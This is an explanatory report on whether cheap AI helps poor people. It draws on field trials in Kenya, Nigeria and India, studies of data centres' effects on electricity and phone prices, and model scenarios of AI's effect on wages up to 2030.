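The trial took place in 2023, and AI models have improved a lot since then. To see what a better model might change, suppose the assistant makes five suggestions. One would raise an owner's profit by $10 a month, and the other four would each lower it by $5. An owner with good judgement, who picks the good suggestion 80% of the time, gains $7 on average, while an owner who picks at random loses $2. If a better model makes two good suggestions out of five, the owner who picks at random gains $1. Struggling owners would stop losing money, but the others would still gain much more.

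Some of the bad choices had little to do with how capable the model was. Whether a kiosk should cut its prices depends on its costs and on what the shop next door charges, and the assistant had only the information the owners typed. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving the assistant a business's accounts and information about its competitors, so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit. But many of the owners who most need help may not keep accounts.

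AI may help businesses more when they use it for record-keeping. *Adopted not embedded* (Malik, Naz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,072 women who run businesses in low- and middle-income countries, most of them comfortable with digital tools. AI had saved time for 69% of them and money for only 18%. Among women who used AI for bookkeeping, finance or operations, 45% reported higher sales, compared with 25% of those who used it only for other things, such as marketing. The survey can't show that AI caused this difference, because businesses that keep good records may have been growing anyway.

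New trials should show whether the Kenyan result holds up. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial with 332 business owners in Kampala. Half of them got an AI mentor that concentrates on understanding customers and increasing demand. They were due to have it for a year, until November 2026, and the study ends in December 2027. The trial has about half as many owners as the Kenyan one, so its margin of error could be around 40% wider, but it also runs longer, which gives good advice more time to take effect. A trial in Indonesia, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, will compare the sales, profits and employment of unregistered businesses with and without AI tools.

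### Tutoring in Nigeria

A tutoring trial in Nigeria found much larger gains than the Kenyan business trial. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, describes the trial, which took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. From the pupils who signed up, 657 were chosen at random for twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. The pupils, typically 15 years old, practised English in pairs on Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that also ran on GPT-4. The teacher started each session with a prepared prompt that steered the chatbot towards tutoring instead of just giving answers, then walked round the room to keep pupils on task.

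These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, AI and computer skills than the 671 pupils who had not won places. The gain on the English questions alone was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The researchers equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, which assumes that pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

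The pupils without places had no extra lessons, so the gain, like the results from the Delhi after-school centres, combines the effect of the software with the effect of up to 18 hours of supervised practice. Also, 36% of pupils with places and 50% of those without missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far this could have distorted the result and found that the effect stayed above zero. But the effect depends heavily on one large school, which had about a third of the sample. Without that school, it falls to 0.16, with a standard error of 0.085.

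The researchers also estimate that a full year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. They assume that every extra day would help as much as the days in a six-week trial did, which seems optimistic.

Pupils from poorer homes gained, but those from better-off homes gained more, so the programme may have widened the gap between them. Pupils who already had higher marks also gained more than those with lower marks. De Simone and colleagues heard that many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before, so these pupils probably spent part of the sessions learning how. If that is the main reason they gained less, the difference in gains should shrink as they get used to computers. Girls gained more than boys, although this may reflect one girls' school that had been doing badly before the trial.

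De Simone and colleagues also summarise two trials in other countries. In Ghana, students given an hour a week to practise with an AI maths tutor on a phone improved by 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, AI helped students with maths but could harm their long-term learning if they relied on it too heavily. A version with prompts designed to protect learning worked better. A pupil alone with an ordinary chatbot may learn less than these trials suggest, because the Nigerian pupils had a teacher, a timetable and well-designed prompts.

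### Primary care in Nairobi

Poor people can also benefit from AI that someone else uses. Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it detects a problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 of 103 officers in 16 clinics to receive the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

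The officers with AI wrote better notes, and expert reviewers more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But their patients did not clearly do better. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

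Treatment seldom failed in either group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Even a small benefit would justify the tool, because it used about 4 cents' worth of AI per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

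An AI that improves the officers' notes has little effect on health if patients don't then get the test or the medicine. Across the trial's two groups, the officers identified about 3,000 patients as being at risk of diabetes but tested only 5.5% of them. They newly diagnosed 285 people with high blood pressure, and about a fifth of those started treatment.

A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Penda already audits its staff regularly, so a clinic with weaker supervision might gain more. But a rural public clinic may not have electronic records for the tool to read.

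### Forecasts and farming advice

Farmers must decide how much land to plant before they know when the rains will come. In a trial in Telangana, in southern India, researchers gave farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages a forecast of the start of the monsoon about 40 days in advance. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, those who learned the rains would come later than they expected planted 22% less land, and those who learned of an earlier start planted 21% more. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 90 cents a month, compared with 100 villages that got no forecast.

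*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560, though the average was presumably lower. In the trial, farmers who expanded their planting earned about $490 more, but the estimate was imprecise, partly because of severe floods. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, does not describe this forecast as AI.

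The results should still apply to AI forecasts of similar accuracy, which are much cheaper to produce. A researcher quoted by the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago programme, says a trained AI weather model can run 100,000 times faster than a conventional one. In 2025 the Indian government worked with the initiative to send AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

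It is harder to tell how much those farmers gained. In phone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025), but some might have done so without the forecast. In another state, Odisha, PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* compares areas where farmers got voice calls and text messages with areas where they got only texts. That can show whether adding calls helps, but not how much farmers gain from the forecast itself.

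Indian farmers who received forecasts by text message in Fafchamps and Minten's trial did not change their behaviour, according to the Innovation Commission (2025). But forecasts are so cheap to send that they can be worth funding even if they help few farmers. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to bring AI forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer. The money would be well spent if one farmer in a hundred gained more than $60.

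A chatbot can answer a farmer's own questions, but following its advice often costs money. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and learns from an app which pest is responsible, but "knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution." Older digital advice services have had some success. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), a trial with 13,675 Indian rice farmers, found that the service modestly increased harvests and greatly reduced the risk of losing the crop.

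Several trials of AI farming advice are still running. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) tests an app called Farmer.Chat with 3,000 farmers in 600 Kenyan villages and ends in March 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) examines whether 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria make better decisions when AI advice also explains how uncertain the returns on fertiliser are. An Ethiopian trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), runs until January 2028.

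### Why the weakest workers gain in some jobs

Early workplace studies found the opposite of the Kenyan result. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave college-educated professionals writing tasks such as press releases and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated about 18% better, and the weaker writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced AI that suggested replies. With the AI, agents solved about 14% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about a third, while the best hardly improved.

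In a call centre, the company supplies the customers, the product, the prices and the phone system. A new agent mainly doesn't know what to say, and the AI provides that knowledge. If an experienced agent solves 30 problems a day, a new one solves 20, and the AI helps anyone reach 28, the new agent solves eight more a day and the experienced one gains nothing.

A self-employed person has to supply what a company provides its employees. Suppose an AI suggests the same new product to two shopkeepers. The first stock costs $50, and the product would then earn $15 a month, but only one shopkeeper has $50 in savings, so the other can't try it. The owner also has to judge whether customers will want the product, and nobody checks that decision before the money is spent.

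The type of task matters too. The weakest workers have the most room to improve at tasks like answering common complaints, where a good reply can't get much better. Running a business has no such limit, and many jobs lie somewhere in between. In the MIT Sloan article, Otis and his co-authors say there is evidence that the most experienced software developers benefit most from AI coding tools. *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldan, 2024) studies a university debating competition.

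Narrower gaps within an occupation may also do little for low earners as a group. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* lists lawyers, software engineers and management consultants among the occupations in which the least skilled workers gained most. It warns that high-income workers could still get most of the productivity gains across the economy. A weak consultant who catches up with a strong one already earned far more than a hotel cleaner, whose work a chatbot can hardly speed up.

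### The trial that would settle it

Of the trials now running, the trial of the Farmer.Chat app is probably the most informative about poor people. It includes thousands of small farmers, covers two growing seasons, and measures income and consumption as well as what farmers learn. A quarter of the villages get the app, a quarter get a video meant to raise farmers' ambitions, a quarter get both, and a quarter get neither. If the video makes the app more useful, motivation is one of the missing inputs. But the trial won't show whether the app would help more if farmers could also afford what it recommends.

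A better design would replace the video with money. Researchers could give poor farmers or traders a current AI assistant, a cash grant, both or neither, and follow their incomes for at least two years. If the assistant raised incomes by $5 a month, the grant by $10 and the combination by $30, the extra $15 would come from having both, and a shortage of money would explain much of why poor people gain little from free AI. If the combination raised incomes by only $15, a shortage of money would not be the explanation. A fifth group could get the assistant and a human adviser who helps them choose among its suggestions, to test whether poor judgement limits their gains.

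Such a trial would have to be large, because estimating whether two things work better together takes about four times as many people as estimating the effect of one of them with the same margin of error. The Kenyan business trial had 640 owners and a margin of about 0.11 standard deviations, so matching its precision would take around 2,500 people in the four main groups. The trial would also have to report separately on those who started out poorest, since their losses in Kenya did not show in the average.

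## Electricity, hardware and other costs that may not fall

Poor people who use AI often gain little because they lack something else, such as money, equipment or customers. Cheap AI doesn't necessarily make those things cheaper, and it can make some of them more expensive, because data centres buy electricity from the same grids as households and AI chips use memory that phones also need. Most of what poor families buy, such as food and housing, depends on land and materials that AI cannot easily make more plentiful.

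### How cheap AI can raise other prices

Suppose a small house costs $200,000 to provide: $50,000 for the plot, $120,000 for the building, and $30,000 for design, permits and paperwork. AI then cuts the last cost to $3,000, saving $27,000. In a town with plenty of building land, builders compete and the house sells for $173,000. In a town where nobody can build on new plots, buyers compete for the same number of houses as before, so the house still sells for $200,000. The price of the plot rises to $77,000, and the landowner gets the whole saving.

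When one input becomes plentiful, income tends to shift to the owners of whatever is still scarce, as long as people can't easily do without the scarce thing. Trammell and Patel compare the plentiful input to water in a desert. If the oasis owners all kept digging wells, they would eventually earn less in total than before. Similarly, people could end up spending a shrinking share of their budgets on AI and a growing share on things it can't provide.

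Total spending on AI can keep rising for a long time if use grows faster than the price falls. If the price of a task falls to a thirteenth in a year and people run 20 times as many tasks, they spend about 54% more. Likewise, if each task uses a fifth as much electricity but people run seven times as many, data centres use 40% more.

American data centres used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). The paper cites a projection that their share will reach 9–17% by 2030. Demand for power has therefore kept growing despite better chips and models.

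### People without a reliable supply

The World Bank and its partner agencies counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2024 the Bank estimated that connecting 250 million Africans would take $30 billion of public money, or $120 per person. Lee and colleagues found a similar cost in Kenya, where a connection cost $739 to build, or about $150 per person for a family of five.

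Connecting everyone would cost about $80 billion to $100 billion, at $120 to $150 per person. Anthropic alone has committed $70 billion to computing power and infrastructure over 12 months. The actual cost of connecting everyone would be higher, because the last villages are the most remote and new customers need power stations as well as wires. Many families would also use very little power once connected, as the Kenyan experiment showed.

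People without electricity at home can still use AI, but they pay much more for the power. Charging a phone every day takes roughly 9 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost less than $2 at American prices. If a shop in a village without electricity sells phone charging at 10 cents a time, charging daily costs $36.50 a year, 25 times the yearly cost of asking a cheap model ten questions a day.

An unreliable electricity supply also limits access to AI. A model in a distant data centre keeps running during a power cut in Lagos, but the user still needs a charged phone and a working phone mast. If the phone and the mast each have power 80% of the time, and their outages are unrelated, both work at once only 64% of the time. Batteries and diesel generators help but add to the cost. Outages are worse for a school that runs an open-weight model on its own computer, or a clinic that can't open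 its electronic records without power, than for a farmer who wants one answer a day and can usually wait.

### Whether data centres raise household power bills

A new data centre can push household electricity prices up or down. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, buys the power for 6 cents each and spends $100 million a year on its lines, so it has to charge 16 cents. A data centre then buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours, and the extra demand raises the wholesale price by 10%, to 6.6 cents. If the existing lines have room, the same $100 million is spread over more sales, and the price the utility has to charge falls to 14.9 cents. If it has to spend another $30 million a year on new lines, that price rises to 17.4 cents.

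Watten and colleagues found that data centres have lowered household electricity prices. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from electricity companies. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states with many and few data centres could mislead. The researchers instead used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centres follow the cables, so the plan affected where data centres went for reasons unrelated to recent power prices. After adjusting for population, economic output and region, they estimated that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered household prices by about 0.4%.

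After those adjustments, the method assumes that highway length affects power prices only through data centres. But states with long highways are often large, and may have had cheaper power for other reasons, such as room for wind farms. Watten and colleagues checked for new power stations of several kinds, and their estimate hardly changed. However, a simpler comparison of the same states over time gave a fall in prices only about a tenth as large, and the main method gave half the effect when limited to 2019–2024.

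Meeks, Pless and colleagues found in *Who Pays for Growth?* (2026) that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised US household electricity prices by 2.1%. At investor-owned utilities, prices rose by an average of 5.6% across all customers. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a smaller effect at publicly owned utilities and none at cooperatives. Prices rose less where the grid became better used, which fits the example of the half-empty lines.

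*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found a rise. Using data on 42 utilities and 385 data centres, they estimate that new data centres added 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total increase. The rise came from centres that rent space to other companies, and the researchers found no discernible rise from those of the largest technology companies.

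A New Jersey State Policy Lab study (2026) of the state found no statistically significant effect at the utility level, where regulators set rates. Its estimates ranged from 35 cents more to $2 less a month, depending on whether the researchers gave more weight to utilities with more customers.

These studies mostly cover years when the grid had spare capacity. Bills were also rising for other reasons, including volatile gas prices and spending on power lines, storm repairs and wildfire prevention, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. Household electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. In July 2026 the average American household paid 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 4.9% more than a year earlier.

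### Where power is already scarce

Wholesale prices react sooner than household bills because grid operators switch on the cheapest available power stations first and more expensive ones as demand grows. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled this process hour by hour across the United States, with and without data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average, and by more than 10% in the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas. Texas saw little effect despite having many data centres, probably because developers there built new power supplies quickly.

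The study also shows how a shortage shifts income to owners. In its model, data centres increased payments to coal, gas and oil power stations by $34.4 billion between 2021 and late 2025, while the cost of running those stations rose by $21.8 billion. The other $12.6 billion was rent, since every station gets the price set by the most expensive one in use. This rent comes to about $20 a year for each American household, although businesses pay much of it directly. Where regulators set prices according to costs, customers should eventually get their part of the rent back.

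The model includes only existing power stations, so it leaves out the long-run effect of building cheaper ones. Watten and colleagues include that effect, but their data end in 2024. Both findings can be right if new demand raises prices for a few years and lowers them once enough new power stations are built. But builders now face long waits for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers and tariffs on Chinese solar panels, and Watten and colleagues warn that such constraints could reverse their result.

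Household electricity prices can also rise before planned data centres are built. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power station owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. Forecasts of demand from data centres push up the auction price, and utilities pass the increase on to customers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, attributes part of the rise in PJM's auction prices to growing demand, mainly from data centres. Rhodium Group agrees that planned centres have already raised prices there.

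*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about two thirds of it from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. New gas power stations near the data centres cut the rise to 0.92 cents.

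Kay and colleagues project that wholesale electricity prices will be about 20% higher in 2028 if data centres grow moderately, and 50% higher if developers build everything they have announced and run it at full power, which they consider highly unlikely. Energy makes up about half of a retail bill, so household prices would rise by around 10% or 25%, respectively. EconoTimes reports a lower preferred estimate from a Dallas Fed paper, with wholesale prices rising 12.3% by 2028.

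To compare these estimates, take a household that pays $60 a month for electricity. At the July 2026 price, that buys about 328 kilowatt-hours.

| Estimate | Change in household price | Change in a $60 monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, 2015–2024 | 0.4% lower for each 10% more capacity | 24 cents less for each 10% |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania study, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents per kWh higher | 56 cents more |
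| Meeks and colleagues, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher | $1.26 more |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas in 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher | $5.38 more |
| Kay and colleagues, moderate growth in 2028 | About 10% higher | $6 more |
| Kay and colleagues, maximum growth in 2028 | About 25% higher | $15 more |

Data centres have had small effects on electricity prices so far, whether up or down, but future effects could be much larger. Forecasts depend on how many of the announced data centres are built and how quickly new power stations open.

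### How higher bills affect poor households

A rise in the price of electricity takes a larger share of poor households' income, because they spend more of it on power. In the earlier example of two households, the cleaner's might spend $60 of its $1,000 monthly income on electricity, or 6%, while the shareholder's might spend $150 of its $5,000, or 3%. A 10% price rise would cost the cleaner's household 0.6% of its income and the shareholder's 0.3%.

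Many families already struggle to pay their utility bills. American utilities disconnected customers 3.5 million times in 2024 and possibly 4 million times in 2025, according to Yañez-Barnuevo in *Data Center Resources*. If data centres have affected bills as little as these studies suggest, they can't have caused most of those disconnections, but families who are behind on their payments have little room for even a small increase.

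CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports a study that found lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Data centres tend to be in richer counties. Kay and colleagues calculate that the median household income is about $81,000 in counties with data centres and $64,000 in those without. But a utility usually charges the same rate across its whole territory, so households in a poor county can pay for lines that serve a rich one. If cooperatives saw no increase, as Meeks and colleagues found, the burden probably fell mostly on rural households that buy from investor-owned utilities.

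### Who pays for new lines and power stations

American utilities earn a regulated return on what they invest, so they have a reason to build for data centres even when other customers share the cost. Martin and Peskoe, in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, argue that utilities attract large technology companies with special rates and shift the cost of the discounts to the public. A data centre can also subsidise other customers when it pays more than it costs to serve, as in the example of the half-empty lines.

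Households also risk paying for power lines built for a data centre that closes early. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines for a data centre and plans to recover $10 million a year for 40 years, ignoring interest. If the centre closes after ten years, $300 million is left to pay, or $600 for each of 500,000 households. A contract that makes the data centre pay for at least 20 years would cut that to $400 each. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued long contracts or minimum bills for large new customers. In Nevada, a special tariff would make Google pay all the costs of the new power generation it needs there, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How AI growth can hyper scale energy equity and affordability*. The paper also recommends discounted rates for poor households.

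State regulators set household electricity rates, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and long-distance transmission lines. In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators that it would impose its own rules for connecting large customers if they did not fix theirs (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order to PJM, one of those operators, did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

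PJM had proposed sometimes cutting off power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory (Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Grid operators filed new proposals in November, some of which include rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The question of who pays was therefore still open at the end of 2026.

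Seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, and more than 300 organisations had joined by October. Anthropic says it will cover any increase in consumer prices that its data centres cause and pay for the grid upgrades they need. A company can pay for its own substation fairly easily, but compensating households for higher wholesale prices is harder, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre. Zhou and colleagues' result for Texas suggests that most of the cost will come from higher wholesale prices.

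The location of data centres also affects electricity costs. Kay and colleagues estimate that the Virginia and Carolinas region had 39% of American data centre computing in 2024 and 2025, but a planner who considered only the cost of generating power would have put less than 1% there and about half in Texas. Developers have other reasons to choose Virginia, such as fast connections to users, but rules that made them pay for the shortages they cause would lead some of them to build elsewhere.

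### The price of phones and computers

A poor household needs a phone or a computer to use AI, and AI data centres compete with the makers of these devices for memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. AI chips use a faster, stacked type of DRAM that takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte. When the three companies make more of it, they make less ordinary memory, and new factories take years to build.

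In December 2025 the market research firm Counterpoint estimated that higher memory prices had raised the cost of parts that year by 20–30% for phones selling under $200 and by 10–15% for more expensive ones. It expected the average phone price to rise about 7% in 2026. In February 2026 another firm, IDC, forecast a 14% rise and warned that phones under $100 might no longer be profitable to make.

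These figures are good evidence that AI demand made basic phones more expensive to produce, but weaker evidence of what poor buyers paid in 2026, because both firms were forecasting. The average price can also rise simply because manufacturers sell fewer cheap phones. The best test would be to track the shop prices of the same basic models through the year in countries such as Nigeria and India.

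Suppose phone makers pass on the full increase in the cost of parts. If an $80 phone contains $60 of parts and their cost rises by 25%, its price rises by $15, or 19%. If a $1,000 phone contains $400 of parts and their cost rises by 12.5%, its price rises by $50, or 5%. For someone living on $3 a day, $15 is five days' income. It would also pay for ten questions a day to a cheap model for about ten years. People who already own a phone can keep it longer, so the main losers are people buying their first one. Cheap laptops have the same problem, which matters for schools and small businesses.

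The memory shortage should end when new factories open, unless AI demand grows as quickly as supply. Until then, memory makers earn extra profit from the scarcity, much as owners of existing power stations do.

### What poor households spend money on

Cheap digital services can only save a household as much as it spends on them. The poorest fifth of American households spent about 33% of their after-tax income on food in 2023 and the richest fifth about 8%, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Housing takes about 40% of the poorest group's spending. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found in 2007 that rural families in poor countries living on less than $1 a day typically spent 56% to 78% of their budgets on food.

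Suppose the cleaner's household spends its $1,000 a month as shown below, including $20 on digital services that AI could provide, such as software, tax preparation and online lessons. If the price of these services falls by 90%, the household saves $18. The last column shows how much the price of each other item would have to fall to save the household $18.

| Item | Monthly spending | Price fall that saves $18 |
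|---|---|---|
| Rent | $400 | 4.5% |
| Food | $200 | 9% |
| Transport | $150 | 12% |
| Electricity and heating | $100 | 18% |
| Phone, data and everything else | $130 | 14% |
| Digital services | $20 | 90% |

The household can now buy everything it bought before for $982, so its real income has risen by 1.8%. A 5% increase in rent would cost $20 and cancel the gain. The $15 increase in a $60 electricity bill under Kay and colleagues' maximum scenario would cancel most of it.

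The 1.8% understates the benefit if the household uses more digital services. Suppose it keeps spending $20 and gets ten times as much. A standard formula gives a gain of 10^0.02 − 1, or 4.7%, assuming that people always spend the same share of their budget on a product. The formula also leaves out the value of services the family could never afford before, such as a private tutor. But the phone bill does not get cheaper, because most of it pays for masts, cables and radio spectrum.

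A very poor family would gain less. If a family spends $365 a year, 1% of it on digital services and 60% on food, a 90% fall in digital prices would save it about $3.30. A 1.5% fall in food prices would save it as much.

### Income from land, energy and minerals

The owners of land, oil and minerals now receive only about 5% of the world's income. They would clearly stand to gain if AI made nearly everything else plentiful, but Trammell and Patel point out that their share used to be much higher and shows few signs of recovering, partly because people have learned to get more from each hectare of land and tonne of fuel.

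Whether resources' share grows depends on how easily people can replace them with other things. The formula for the shares of capital and labour also works for the shares of resources and everything else. Suppose machines, software and labour together become ten times as productive, while the supply of resources and the efficiency with which people use them stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Natural resources' share of income |
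|---|---|
| Before the change | 5% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2% |

If resources are hard to replace, their owners could end up with a third of all income. But if AI also made resource use ten times as efficient, through better crops, solar panels or materials, the owners' share would stay at 5% in every row. The share would rise only if AI improved everything else much faster than resource use. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen eventually, as solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

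A country with the right resources can benefit sooner. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But resources don't necessarily belong to the people who live near them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources, according to figures from Piketty that Trammell and Patel cite. Unless governments tax income from resources, a rise in its share of total income would mostly help whoever holds the mining rights.

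Rising land prices would help some poor people and hurt others. A small farmer who owns two hectares would be better off, while a tenant farmer would pay more rent and a landless labourer in the city would pay more for food.

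## What cheaper AI does to wages

Most poor families live mainly on what they earn, so a small change in pay can matter more to them than a large fall in the price of AI. The cleaner's household, with $1,000 a month, saved $18 a month when AI cut the price of its digital services by 90%. A 2% change in pay would raise or lower its income by $20 a month, which is more than that saving. Some economists think AI could change wages by far more than 2%, up for some workers and down for others.

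### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study how AI affects pay by treating each job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), a plain-language companion to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, gives the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it might chart vital signs or order supplies by itself. The nurse may also get new tasks, such as checking how well an AI sorts patients by urgency.

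When AI takes over some tasks, the people who do the remaining ones can become more valuable. Suppose a home repair costs $1,000, with $400 going to office staff for quotes, permits and billing, and $600 to the repairer. If AI does the office work for $100, the office staff lose that work, the price falls to $700, and more people order repairs. If there are too few repairers, customers bid up their pay. In the extreme case, where nobody new can learn the trade, the price returns to $1,000 and repairers earn $900 for work that used to pay $600, much like the landowner in the housing example. But if former office staff can become repairers, they compete for the work and pay falls again.

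AI that only helps office staff can also reduce how many of them employers need. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so customers buy about 5% more of a task that gets 10% cheaper. If the price falls because each worker does the task 10% faster, employers need about 5% fewer hours of work.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use this approach to model the American economy up to 2030. They divide workers into two groups. The "cognitive" group, about 62% of workers, has management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest do mostly manual or personal work, such as building, cleaning, cooking and driving. In their model, AI can do or speed up only cognitive tasks. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups, but are much less likely to be hired in the second.

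The three scenarios make different assumptions about AI in 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
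| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. By the same measure, AI was involved in only about 1.4% of work in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely any scenario is.

The model gives these results for 2030. The first five rows compare each scenario with an economy without AI:

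| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

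In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI, but workers get 45.2% of it instead of 60%. Their total income is almost unchanged (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598, compared with 0.60), so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. The average wage still rises by 9.7%, because almost the same total is split among about 8% fewer workers.

Manual workers as a group gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. A fifth of cognitive jobs disappear, and the rest pay 11.5% less than they would have without AI, so cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

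Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI.

### Scarce capital and slow-moving pay

Less of the gain reaches wages when investors are slow to supply the chips, buildings and power stations that AI needs. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what it earns. Other assumptions give very different results for the average wage in 2030, again compared with no AI:

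| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

The first row shows that AI can lower the average wage while making the country richer. The last row is the long-run result from growth theory, in which investment brings the return on capital back to normal.

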